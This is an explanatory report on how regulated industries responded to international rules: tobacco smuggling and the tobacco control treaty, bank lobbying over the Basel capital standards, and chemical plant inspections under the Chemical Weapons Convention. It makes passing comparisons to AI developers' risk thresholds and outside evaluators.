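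### Who tracks the cigarettes

Smuggled cigarettes are cheap because they avoid tax, so they weaken tobacco taxation, the most effective policy against smoking. Investigators in the 1990s found that manufacturers, which often warn that higher taxes will increase smuggling, had been supplying traders who fed the black market. In 2004 Philip Morris International settled a smuggling dispute with the European Community without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay more than $1 billion over 12 years and to control its distribution more tightly.

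Governments that wanted to trace smuggled packets needed a code on each one and a database recording where it had been. Philip Morris had developed a system called Codentify, and in 2010 licensed it free to its three largest international rivals. The four companies then promoted it to governments. Critics objected that an industry with a history of supplying smugglers would control the codes and therefore the evidence of its own conduct.

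In 2012 the convention's parties adopted a separate treaty, the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products. It requires parties to track cigarette packets and forbids them to delegate their duties to the tobacco industry. In 2016 the cigarette companies transferred Codentify, their packet-tracking system, to a technology firm called Inexto. Supporters could then describe Codentify as independent, but campaigners pointed to Inexto's continuing links with the industry.

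The protocol took effect in 2018, but only about 70 parties have joined it, well under half the number that have joined the convention. Assunta found at least 20 governments collaborating with tobacco companies through formal agreements, training or joint enforcement against smuggling. Seventeen of them had not joined the protocol. Customs services with little money may welcome free technology and training from the companies they are supposed to monitor.

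### Did the convention reduce smoking?

The two best-known evaluations seem to contradict each other. In *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention*, Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017) counted how many of five policies (taxes, smoke-free places, warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting) each of 126 countries had adopted at the strictest level in 2007 and 2014. They then compared the increase in that number with the change in smoking between 2005 and 2015. Three of the seven researchers worked for WHO.

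Each additional policy was associated with an average fall in smoking of 1.57 percentage points. After adjustment for region, income and treaty membership, the figure was 0.94 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 1.76. The policies seemed to work about equally well in countries outside the treaty, though the sample included only ten. Parties to the treaty were more likely than other countries to adopt the policies, but still not very likely to do so. By 2014, 51 of the 126 countries had none of the five policies at the strictest level, and only one had all five. Just 16 had a complete advertising ban, which parties are expected to introduce within five years.

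Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tested whether the treaty itself had changed how much the world smoked. They collected cigarette consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which accounted for over 95 per cent of the world total. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so they looked for a faster fall after 2003. Their first method divided each year's change into parts:

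change in consumption = earlier trend + jump after 2003 + change in slope after 2003

If the treaty had worked, the jump or the change in slope should have been negative, but both estimates were slightly positive and neither was statistically significant. Dating the treaty's effect from 1999, when negotiations began, or from when it became binding in each country did not significantly change these results. The second method predicted each country's consumption after 2003 from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and human development. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, but the gap would have had to exceed 364 to be significant.

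Gravely and colleagues asked whether the policies work, while Hoffman and colleagues asked whether adopting a treaty that recommends them sped up the worldwide decline. A treaty can recommend effective policies and still change little if few governments adopt them.

Another difference is that Gravely and colleagues measured the share of people who smoke and gave each country equal weight, while Hoffman and colleagues measured cigarette consumption and weighted countries by population. China therefore had far more influence on Hoffman and colleagues' result.

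The two papers' numbers are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. The average country in Gravely's sample added about 0.8 of a policy. At 0.94 to 1.57 percentage points per policy, that accounts for roughly 0.75 to 1.25 points of the 2.55-point fall in smoking. Smoking started at about 25 per cent, so this means 3 to 5 per cent fewer smokers. If the average adult smoked around 1,100 cigarettes a year and consumption fell in proportion, the policies would have cut that by 33 to 55 cigarettes. Hoffman's second method could not reliably detect an effect several times that size. The first could detect an effect only if the yearly decline sped up by about 25 cigarettes per adult, or some 250 over a decade. Hoffman's results therefore cast doubt on a large effect but cannot exclude a small one.

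Hoffman and colleagues' most worrying result is that by 2013 adults in rich countries were each smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in poor and middle-income countries were each smoking over 500 more. With about 1 billion adults in the first group and more than 3 billion in the second, the increase would outweigh the reduction, a leakage rate of at least 150 per cent. They suggest that companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, but they had no data on marketing. They also mention that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries.

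Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) later reached the opposite conclusion in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They compared the ten years before and after each country ratified, looking mainly at people under 25. Across 170 countries, excluding China, they estimated 24 million fewer young smokers than earlier trends implied. The improvement was greatest in the poorest countries, but in rich countries the decline in young people's smoking rate slowed. They argue that Hoffman and colleagues were wrong to rely on trends going back to 1970 and to treat 2003, when few countries had ratified, as the main starting point.

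That estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. It also relies on data that fill gaps between surveys with modelled figures. Hoffman and colleagues had avoided such data because smoothing can hide a sudden change. Paraje and colleagues analysed China separately and found that smoking among under-25s rose from 10.7 to 13.1 per cent in the decade after ratification. They suggest that the state companies' interest in sales helps explain the rise.

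There is good evidence that the policies reduce smoking, and reasonable evidence that the treaty encouraged some of them. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, found that countries that had been parties for longer were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings. The treaty's effect on smoking worldwide is much less certain, and since almost every country joined, researchers have few non-members to compare with members.

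### Interference in 2025

Assunta's index scores 100 countries on how well they keep the tobacco industry out of policy, with a lower score meaning less interference. Of the 90 countries also scored in the previous edition, 46 got worse and 34 improved. The Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States scored worst, and none of them is a party to the convention. Joining may help governments resist the industry, or countries with powerful tobacco companies may be less willing to join. China and the Philippines received the worst possible score for letting the industry take part in making policy.

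Most recorded interference delays or weakens laws. Georgia postponed plain packaging three times, for more than seven years in total. Malaysia dropped a plan to ban tobacco sales to anyone born in 2007 or later, and its deputy health minister admitted in parliament that the tobacco and vaping industries had lobbied successfully against it.

With funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation, campaign groups in each country compile the scores from public information. An open government may therefore look worse than a secretive one. Changes in the scores can also reflect policy as much as lobbying. RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) reports that New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd, partly because it had repealed its ban on sales to future generations.

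Delegations from 160 parties met in Geneva in November 2025 and adopted decisions calling for more action on the environmental damage from tobacco and on companies' legal liability, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability* (2025). But they could not agree to ban plastic cigarette filters or to strengthen rules on marketing e-cigarettes and other new products (Sassmannshausen, 2025, *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*). Sassmannshausen blames both industry interference and disagreements between governments. According to Tobacco Reporter, a trade magazine, delegates weakened many of the strictest proposals or made them voluntary, and postponed broader measures until 2027.

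### Heated tobacco and nicotine pouches

Heated tobacco devices and nicotine pouches might give cigarette companies the substitute they lacked in 2003. The devices warm tobacco without burning it, and the pouches, which users place under the lip, contain no tobacco leaf. Smoke causes most of the harm from cigarettes, so smokers who switch completely probably reduce their risk considerably. Philip Morris International earned nearly 40 per cent of its revenue from smoke-free products in 2024.

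Supporters of these products argue that the treaty's institutions are obstructing a way to end smoking that companies would willingly adopt. Filter's *“Ugly” COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage* points out that the convention itself includes harm reduction among its strategies, and cites New Zealand, where smoking fell quickly after the country encouraged smokers to switch. Filter's publisher has accepted grants from tobacco companies, but the argument is serious, because a company that can earn as much from pouches as from cigarettes has less reason to defend cigarettes.

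Opponents argue that e-cigarettes and heated tobacco mainly add customers and restore the industry's access to officials. The World Heart Federation's *Rejecting Harmful Narratives* says that these products have limited value for quitting smoking outside controlled settings and are associated with heart disease. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *PMI sidesteps global health treaty to lobby councils* (2020) found that Philip Morris had offered to work with British local authorities and schools as part of a campaign to "unsmoke" the country, while seeking a market for its heated tobacco. By May 2025, at least 46 countries had banned e-cigarettes and heated tobacco but still allowed cigarettes.

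The companies' behaviour so far suggests that their incentives have only partly changed. CFC makers could sell their expensive substitutes because governments were restricting CFCs. Cigarettes remain legal and very profitable, and Philip Morris shipped slightly more of them in 2024 than in 2023. Companies can also raise prices as sales fall, because many smokers are addicted and keep buying. For example, a company that sells 1 billion packets at a profit of 50 cents each earns $500 million. If it loses a tenth of its sales but raises its profit to 60 cents a packet, it earns $540 million.

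A company in that position gains most by selling both products. It has good reason to support lower taxes on heated tobacco, as Ukraine's tobacco producers did, and much less reason to support a deadline for ending cigarette sales. Governments could change these incentives by making cigarettes steadily less profitable while allowing a regulated market in the alternatives, though they would have to accept that some people who never smoked will start using nicotine.

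## Banks and the Basel capital standards

Unlike cigarette companies under the tobacco convention, banks can keep their main business under capital rules, though each loan may earn less for their shareholders. Banks therefore fight mostly over how strict the rules are and who does the calculations.

The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland. Central bank governors from the main rich economies set it up in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left foreign banks with unpaid claims. The Basel Committee (2018) says in its charter that its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus and commit to putting the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date. The standards are minimums, so a country can demand more. Legislatures or regulators then write national versions,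 which banks apply.

A bank that falls short of the standards faces consequences under national law. In the United States, it must limit dividends and discretionary bonuses, according to *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026), a memo to the Federal Reserve's board from staff members Aiken, Barger and colleagues. Countries risk little more than a bad grade from the other members of the Basel Committee if they depart from the standards.

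### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. The bank lends this money out together with money from depositors and other creditors. If a bank has lent $100, using $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, its shareholders absorb the first $8 of losses. Any further loss falls on depositors or, if the government steps in, on taxpayers.

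Because some loans are safer than others, the rules assign each asset a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts in the calculation:

capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

The denominator of the capital ratio is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The first Basel standard set the minimum ratio at 8 per cent, so a loan of 100 with a risk weight of 100 per cent needs 100 × 100% × 8% = 8 of capital. The second standard gave well-secured home loans a weight of 35 per cent, at which a loan of 100 needs 2.8.

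If each loan earns 1 a year after costs, the shareholders' return is 12.5 per cent at the full weight and nearly 36 per cent at the lower weight. A bank with 8 of capital could also lend about 286 at the lower weight, but only 100 at the full weight. A bank therefore gains by persuading its supervisor that an asset is safe, even if it isn't.

### From fixed weights to internal models

Basel I, agreed in 1988, used only a few risk weights. Loans to rich countries' governments had a weight of zero, most home loans 50 per cent and loans to companies 100 per cent. A bank needed no more capital for a loan to a company close to bankruptcy than for a loan to the safest manufacturer, so it could earn more by choosing riskier borrowers within the same category.

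Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks use internal models if their supervisor approved. A bank with approval estimated how likely each borrower was to default and how much it would then lose, and put those estimates into the Basel Committee's formula for required capital. Banks without approved models used standard risk weights. Frontier AI developers have a similar freedom when they write their own risk thresholds.

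A small change in a bank's estimate of default risk can substantially reduce the capital it must hold. Suppose a loan of 100 to a large company has two and a half years to run, and the bank expects to lose 45 per cent of it if the company defaults. Under the Basel II formula, the bank needs about 7.4 of capital if it puts the chance of default within a year at 1 per cent, and about 5.6 if it puts the chance at 0.5 per cent. It could take many years of default data to find out which estimate was better.

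World Politics Review's *Regulating Finance* criticises this reliance on banks' own models and data, and notes that the major international banks entered the 2008 crisis with little capital and too much debt. The models can explain only part of that weakness, because European banks had barely begun to use Basel II when the crisis came and the large American commercial banks were still under Basel I. Both standards also let banks meet most of the 8 per cent requirement with instruments that absorbed losses less reliably than ordinary shares, so common equity could be as little as 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

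The crisis made governments willing to demand more. Basel III, agreed in 2010, raised the minimum for common equity to 4.5 per cent and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. It also set a minimum ratio of capital to unweighted total assets, which a bank cannot improve by adjusting its models. The Committee added a surcharge for the largest banks. In 2017 it completed the package by restricting internal models. Under its "output floor", a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure the standard weights would give. If all of a bank's loans had a standard weight of 100 per cent and a modelled weight of 35 per cent, the floor would raise the capital it needs per 100 of lending from 2.8 to 5.8.

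### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

The Basel Committee tested banks' internal models before it restricted them, and published the results in *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). Supervisors compared more than 100 large banks and found that average risk weights varied considerably. Up to three quarters of the variation reflected differences in what the banks owned, as the rules intend. To isolate the rest, the supervisors then asked 32 international banks to rate the same governments, banks and companies.

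The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed about how risky each one was. The supervisors calculated how much these disagreements could change a capital ratio of 10 per cent. The difference was within one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and as much as two points in either direction at the extremes. For example, a bank might report capital of 10 against risk-weighted assets of 100, a ratio of 10 per cent. If a typical bank's estimates would have put those assets at 125, the comparable ratio is 8 per cent.

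Banks' ratings of governments varied most and their ratings of companies least. Few of these borrowers ever default, so banks had little data and even honest estimates would differ. The test therefore can't show how many banks chose low estimates so that they could hold less capital. It also covered only the kinds of loan that make up about 40 per cent of the participants' risk-weighted lending, and the supervisors assumed that each bank treated all its loans of those kinds the same way. The Basel Committee later tested assets that banks hold for trading and found that banks' estimates typically differed more for more complex positions.

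Despite those limits, the test showed that two banks could obey the law and still report noticeably different ratios for the same risks. A supervisor who looks only at reported ratios would miss this, much as ozone officials missed the feedstock emissions that companies had never measured.

### The European Union's grade

In 2012 the Committee also began to check whether its members had adopted the standards faithfully. Walter's *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* describes an earlier understanding among the major countries not to look too closely at each other's implementation. The Committee now sends teams of officials from other members to compare each rulebook with the Basel text. They grade 14 parts and the whole as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

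In December 2014 the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) graded the EU's rules materially non-compliant overall, the second-lowest grade. It rated eight parts of the rules compliant and four largely compliant. It rated the rules on internal models for loans materially non-compliant, partly because banks that used models could permanently leave government debt out of them. It gave the lowest grade to the rules on the risk that the other party to a derivatives contract will fail to pay. The EU had exempted contracts with certain customers from a charge for losses when the other party's credit weakens.

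Some of these departures were deliberate. The EU reduced the risk weights on loans to small businesses to protect credit and growth, according to a European Commission statement republished by Mondo Visione. The size of the discount fits that purpose. Basel III's new buffer raised total required capital from 8 to 10.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and the EU multiplied the weight on small-business loans by 0.7619, which is 8 ÷ 10.5. A loan of 100 at full weight would have needed 10.5 of capital, and the discount brought that back to 8, cancelling the increase for a politically popular group of borrowers.

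Other disagreements were about how to read the text. EU law gave the 35 per cent weight to the well-secured part of a home loan and a higher weight to the rest. The assessors thought that no part of a loan should get the 35 per cent weight unless the whole loan qualified for it. If a family borrows 90 to buy a house worth 100, the EU's method treats the first 80 as well secured and weights the remaining 10 at 100 per cent. Risk-weighted assets are then 28 + 10 = 38, and the bank needs about 3 of capital. If the whole loan is weighted at 100 per cent, the bank needs 7.2. The EU replied that collateral protects the first 80 equally well whatever the size of the loan, which is a reasonable argument about risk.

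The grade measured formal adherence to the Basel standards and is weak evidence of how safe European banks were. The assessors compared rulebooks without verifying what banks did and, under the Committee's method, gave no credit where EU rules were stricter. The EU answered that every bank in the sample was well capitalised even after correcting for the differences. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* notes that the United States was graded largely compliant and every other jurisdiction reviewed by then was graded compliant.

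The EU faced no penalty, and it kept the small-business discount and the derivatives exemptions when it overhauled its capital law in 2019 and again in 2024.

### Lending that moved outside the banks

Capital rules apply to banks, but mortgage companies, investment funds and other companies that do not take deposits also lend. These companies, often called shadow banks, are the outside producers in this regime. Leakage occurs when lending moves to them or to parts of a bank's own business that the rules do not cover.

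Before 2008, banks created much of the leakage themselves. Under Basel I, a bank needed no capital for a promise to lend if the promise lasted less than a year. Banks set up separate companies that bought loans with money from short-term investors, and promised to lend to these companies if the investors withdrew. A bank needed $8 of capital to keep $100 of business loans, but if it moved the loans into such a company, it needed none for the promise. In 2007 the investors withdrew, and many banks had to bear the losses.

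Since the crisis, independent lenders have taken over much of the American mortgage market. Aiken and colleagues write that excessive capital requirements for mortgages "may have accelerated migration" of some activities to non-banks. *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* (Wiener, 2026) likewise describes home loans as a market that banks had sidelined. Both argued for lower requirements, so neither is a neutral source.

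Academic research partly supports them. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, found that non-banks nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015. The paper attributes about 60 per cent of non-banks' growth to regulation and about 30 per cent to better technology. Regulation here includes lawsuits and stricter supervision as well as capital rules, so the leakage from capital standards alone must be smaller. Banks withdrew most where regulation burdened them most, but non-banks replaced only part of the lost lending, so the leakage rate in this market was probably below 100 per cent.

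Some of the risk also returns to the banks, because mortgage companies and investment funds borrow from them. A bank may replace risky home loans with one large loan to a lender that makes the same kind of home loans.

The parties to the ozone treaty closed their markets to countries outside it. American regulators have instead mostly tried to win business back from non-banks by easing the rules on banks. Their 2026 proposals would reduce risk weights on many mortgages and remove a capital penalty on the right to collect mortgage payments. Banks can therefore use the loss of business to non-banks as an argument for weaker standards, and the argument grows stronger as non-banks expand.

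### Did large banks write Basel II?

In *From failure to failure*, Lall (2012) blames the shortcomings of the Basel standards on regulatory capture. In a related book chapter, he argues that large international banks manipulated Basel II at the expense of smaller competitors and financial stability. He stresses that the large banks learned of the Basel Committee's plans early and helped shape them before smaller banks and other interested groups could respond.

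Banks' internal risk models cost a lot to build, so mainly large banks could use them to reduce their capital requirements. In 2005, American regulators tested Basel II on data from 26 banks and found that it would cut their total required capital by about 15 per cent.

Young (2012) used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* and reached a more mixed conclusion. Lobbyists had easy access to the Committee but did not reliably influence it, and regulators rejected some of what the banks wanted. For example, the industry had hoped to calculate required capital with complete models of a bank's loans, but the Committee let banks estimate only the inputs to a formula that it controlled.

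The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Lall looks mainly at who gained from the final rules and Young at whether the banks' requests succeeded. A bank can lose most of its requests and still win the one worth the most money. But a bank's gain doesn't prove that lobbying caused it. Regulators had their own reason to want finer measures of risk, since Basel I treated all companies alike. The evidence supports the claim that large banks strongly influenced the choice of internal models, but gives less support to the claim that they controlled the Committee.

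Banks also had conflicting interests. Lall (2014) studied the negotiations over Basel II and Basel III, focusing on the battles within the banking sector over who would gain from the rules. DuPont and ICI had similarly disagreed over how fast to phase out HCFCs.

### The American endgame

In the United States, banks and regulators call the 2017 revisions the "Basel III endgame". The Committee's members were supposed to apply them from January 2023, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. American regulators did not publish their proposal until July 2023. Several regional banks had failed that spring, and the regulators wanted to extend the stricter rules to all banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

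They estimated that required common equity would rise by 16 per cent across the affected banks. *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (Roland, 2026) gives 19 per cent, which applied only to the largest banks.

The banks responded with an unusually public campaign. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, paid for television advertisements warning that families and small businesses would find it harder to borrow. In December 2023 the heads of the largest banks criticised the plan before a Senate committee. Trade groups argued that regulators had relied on unpublished data, which could have been grounds for a lawsuit. Housing groups and renewable energy developers also objected, because the proposal would have raised the capital that banks had to hold against some of the lending and investment these groups relied on.

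In March 2024 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, told Congress to expect broad changes to the proposal. In September Michael Barr, the official in charge of bank supervision, outlined a new version that would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 9 per cent. The agencies never formally issued it. After President Trump took office in 2025, Michelle Bowman, who had opposed the original proposal, replaced Barr in that role.

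In March 2026 the regulators started again, proposing the new Basel rule together with a lower capital surcharge for the largest banks. They had separately proposed changes to the stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates each bank's losses in a hypothetical recession and uses the estimate to set how much extra capital the bank must hold.

| Date | Plan | Projected change in required common equity |
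|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Original proposal | +16% for all affected banks; +19% for the largest |
| September 2024 | Barr's revised version | +9% for the largest |
| March 2026 | New Basel rule alone | +1.4% for the largest |
| March 2026 | New Basel rule and lower surcharge | −2.4% for the largest |
| March 2026 | Both, with the stress-test changes | −4.8% for the largest |

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives the 16 and 9 per cent estimates, and the 2026 figures come from Aiken and colleagues. The 4.8 per cent cut includes the surcharge and the stress tests, so comparing it with the 19 per cent rise exaggerates how much the Basel rule changed. Under the Basel rule alone, the projected rise for the largest banks shrank from 19 to 1.4 per cent.

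The money at stake explains the effort. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* puts the 4.8 per cent cut at about $42.1 billion in capital, or nearly $9 billion per percentage point. At that rate, the original 19 per cent increase would have come to about $167 billion. Shareholders would still have owned this capital, but banks could not have paid it out or used it to support more lending.

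The campaign probably had its clearest effect between 2023 and 2024, when the projected rise halved under the same president and largely the same officials. The later reduction is harder to attribute to lobbying because it followed a change of government. Regulators also had substantive reasons to soften the rule. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) argues that parts of the rules may need recalibration almost two decades after the crisis. Some trading and operational losses would have counted in both the stress tests and the new Basel rule. The proposal was also stricter than the international standard in that it would have abolished internal models for loans.

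Only one Federal Reserve governor voted against the March proposals (Mayer Brown, 2026, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*). The board finalized the stress-test changes in September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote on the Basel rule by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Even then, the United States would be almost four years late.

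Britain and the EU did not want to burden their own banks with the new standards before American competitors had to meet them. The Bank of England postponed its version several times. In January 2025 it moved the start from January 2026 to January 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans. The EU applied most of its rules in January 2025 but twice delayed the part on trading by a year, to January 2027, citing the need for fair competition. Reactor vendors had faced the same problem when a rival's government allowed a sale that their own had refused. In banking, the United States was home to many of the strongest competitors, so its delay led Britain and the EU to delay too.

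### High adherence, weaker content

None of these governments rejected the Basel standards. Belonging to the system has value even for countries that seem to need it least. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, asks why countries with small banks that have never operated abroad adopt rules intended for banks with trillions of dollars in assets. Her research suggests that they do so largely for the sake of reputation. Politicians want to reassure foreign investors, and regulators want the respect of their peers. A bank that does expand abroad also benefits if foreign supervisors recognise the rules it follows at home.

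Countries give up little by adopting the standards because each writes its own version. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* compares national rules with the international text in eight areas and finds that local changes have caused material divergence. A government can adopt the whole framework but weaken the few provisions that matter most to its banks or voters. It would lose its say in future standards if it left the Committee, but it risks at most a poor grade if it lowers the capital requirement for loans to small businesses.

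The standards are also minimums, so a country that exceeds them can reduce its requirements without breaching them. The United States adds its own stress tests and uses a tougher formula for the surcharge than the Committee's. Its regulators can relax both while adopting more of Basel III than before. Aiken and colleagues could therefore describe the 2026 proposal as generally consistent with international standards, although the whole package would reduce the largest banks' requirements.

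The Committee sometimes moves a standard closer to the rules of a country that broke it. In September 2014, shortly before the EU received its grade, the Committee decided to make major changes to the derivatives charge that the EU had only partly adopted. The EU then argued that it made little sense to change its law until the new version was ready. Because members decide by consensus, a large economy that dislikes a provision can ask to renegotiate it instead of leaving.

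Banks were much stronger when the weakening began than they were in 2008. Large American banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion. The Basel minimums account for only part of this increase, because national stress tests and surcharges also contributed. If the banks paid out the full $42 billion that the 2026 package would release, they would give up about 4 per cent of the increase.

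## Chemical and drug companies facing weapons inspectors

Unlike banks, which were used to showing supervisors their books long before the Basel standards, chemical companies had no history with arms inspectors, because earlier arms control treaties mostly covered governments' own weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors have visited private factories since 1997 to check that nobody is making poison gas. A plan for similar visits under the biological weapons treaty collapsed in 2001. American chemical companies helped write the rules for chemical inspections and lobbied for them, while American drug and biotechnology companies opposed a central part of the biological plan.

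Inspectors need to enter civilian plants because chemical weapons and ordinary products share ingredients. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of thiodiglycol, which is used as a solvent in ballpoint pen ink and can be turned into mustard agent in one step. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants.

### Why chemical companies supported inspections

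American chemical companies had once opposed this kind of treaty. Some of them made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. During the Vietnam War, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced large companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90 per cent of American chemical capacity, began supporting a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made such weapons, so they would lose no sales. The association also expected better rules if it joined the talks than if it waited for the result, and it knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad.

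The main remaining risk was that inspectors would learn trade secrets. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who led the association's work on the treaty, said a good treaty meant "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". The industry spent the next few years trying to reduce those losses. Executives from ten companies met American officials regularly. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe promised to work with governments for a ban, and they later advised the negotiators in Geneva. The Indian defence research institute IDSA (2012) considers industry's support critical to many countries' ratification.

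Companies also rehearsed inspections, as did governments. Canada and the Netherlands submitted a report on a joint trial inspection to the Conference on Disarmament in 1991. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing that April, the association's president, Fred Webber, testified that its members had put the inspection and record-keeping rules through "live-fire tests over and over again" and had tried out the reporting forms. Webber, who was there to promote the treaty, also cited specific protections for companies. Those subject to routine inspections could negotiate an agreement on how inspectors would work at their site, and an inspector who wrongly disclosed information would be personally liable.

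The industry wanted a wider range of plants inspected than governments did. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients. Plants that already made the sensitive chemicals were mostly in Western countries, so a broader rule would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. DuPont had similarly wanted limits on CFCs to apply to its European rivals. Negotiators expanded coverage, but not as far as the industry had asked. The United States worried about exposing secret military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

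### The trade ban and the Senate vote

Parties to the convention may not trade its more dangerous listed chemicals with countries outside it, a restriction similar to the ozone treaty's trade ban. The convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, and American companies stood to lose business if the Senate had not approved it by then. Webber had estimated the loss at up to $600 million a year in exports, but at the hearing he corrected this to $500–600 million in exports and imports combined. The industry exported over $60 billion a year, so even the uncorrected figure was only about 1 per cent of its exports.

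Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, argued that the true loss was smaller still. He said that a single pesticide, amiton, accounted for more than half of the association's revised export figure and went largely to countries that had not ratified the treaty. If he was right, American companies would lose those sales by joining the treaty, not by staying out. Webber did not have the numbers to answer him. The trade ban helps explain why the association lobbied so urgently in 1997, but concern for reputation better explains why it had by then supported a ban on chemical weapons for almost two decades.

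Opponents also said that the association spoke for big business. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee that regulation protects large companies from competition because they cope with it much better than small ones. The Office of Technology Assessment also expected reporting to burden small firms more. But Senator Joseph Biden pointed out that 90 per cent of the roughly 2,000 affected companies would only have to fill in a short form. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists a second chemical association, with over 260 mostly small members, among the supporters. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April.

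The United States was slow to comply despite industry's support. In 1999, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the United States was violating the treaty because its declaration of industrial sites was late. Other countries did not want repeat inspections before American plants had received their first, so inspectors who could have made two or three industry visits a week had little to do.

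### An inspection step by step

A company's duties depend on which chemicals it handles and in what quantity. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules and has a fourth category for other plants that make organic chemicals in bulk. The table's thresholds and notice periods come from the Office of Technology Assessment, and the plant counts come from the OPCW (2025) report on its work in 2024.

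| Group | Typical chemicals | Declare above (per year) | Notice of inspection | Plants open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents, with little or no commercial use | 100 grams | 24 hours | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | Key ingredients with some commercial use | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 48 hours | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | Ingredients with large commercial uses | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 374 | 10 (3%) |
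| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

If a plant made 250 tonnes of an unlisted organic solvent containing sulphur last year, the company must report it to its government because the output is above the 30-tonne threshold. The government must send the information to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. Inspectors may also visit the plant, since its output exceeds the 200-tonne threshold for inspecting plants of this kind. A company with a Schedule 2 chemical must report more, including how much it processed, consumed and traded, and what it expects to do next year.

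The OPCW picks plants in the two largest groups partly at random and gives the government five days' notice. Inspectors can enter the site, but inside the plant they work under *managed access*, which means the government, together with the company, negotiates which areas, equipment and records they may see. They must still be able to establish that the plant is not making weapons. AI companies face a similar negotiation when they admit outside evaluators.

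William Reinsch, a senior official at the US Department of Commerce, explained to the Senate how this would protect a firm such as Dixie Chemical of Texas. Dixie's representative feared that visitors could copy its processes by seeing how it arranged its production line and what temperatures it used. Reinsch said officials would ask the company beforehand what it wanted to hide and write limits on what inspectors could see into an agreement. For example, the company could cover its temperature gauges and still show inspectors its storage tanks.

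Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, doubted that managed access would be enough to protect secrets. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, analysts had worked out classified details from samples they took outside the building. Reinsch answered that escorts had procedures for controlling what the instruments revealed. Bailey's example is a serious objection to managed access where inspectors can take samples freely, but inspectors took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

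Inspections last up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or unlisted plant and up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant. In their reports for 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about whether a plant was complying, though 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases they recommended adding information to the declaration. Three visits were unnecessary because errors in the declarations had made the plants appear subject to inspection when they were not.

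A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. In a background paper for the United Nations, the OPCW (2025) notes that no party has ever asked for one.

### What inspectors miss

Governments had declared 5,502 plants by the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. At the 2024 rate, a plant in the largest group has about a 27 per cent chance of a visit in ten years:

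1 − (1 − 137/4,441)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27

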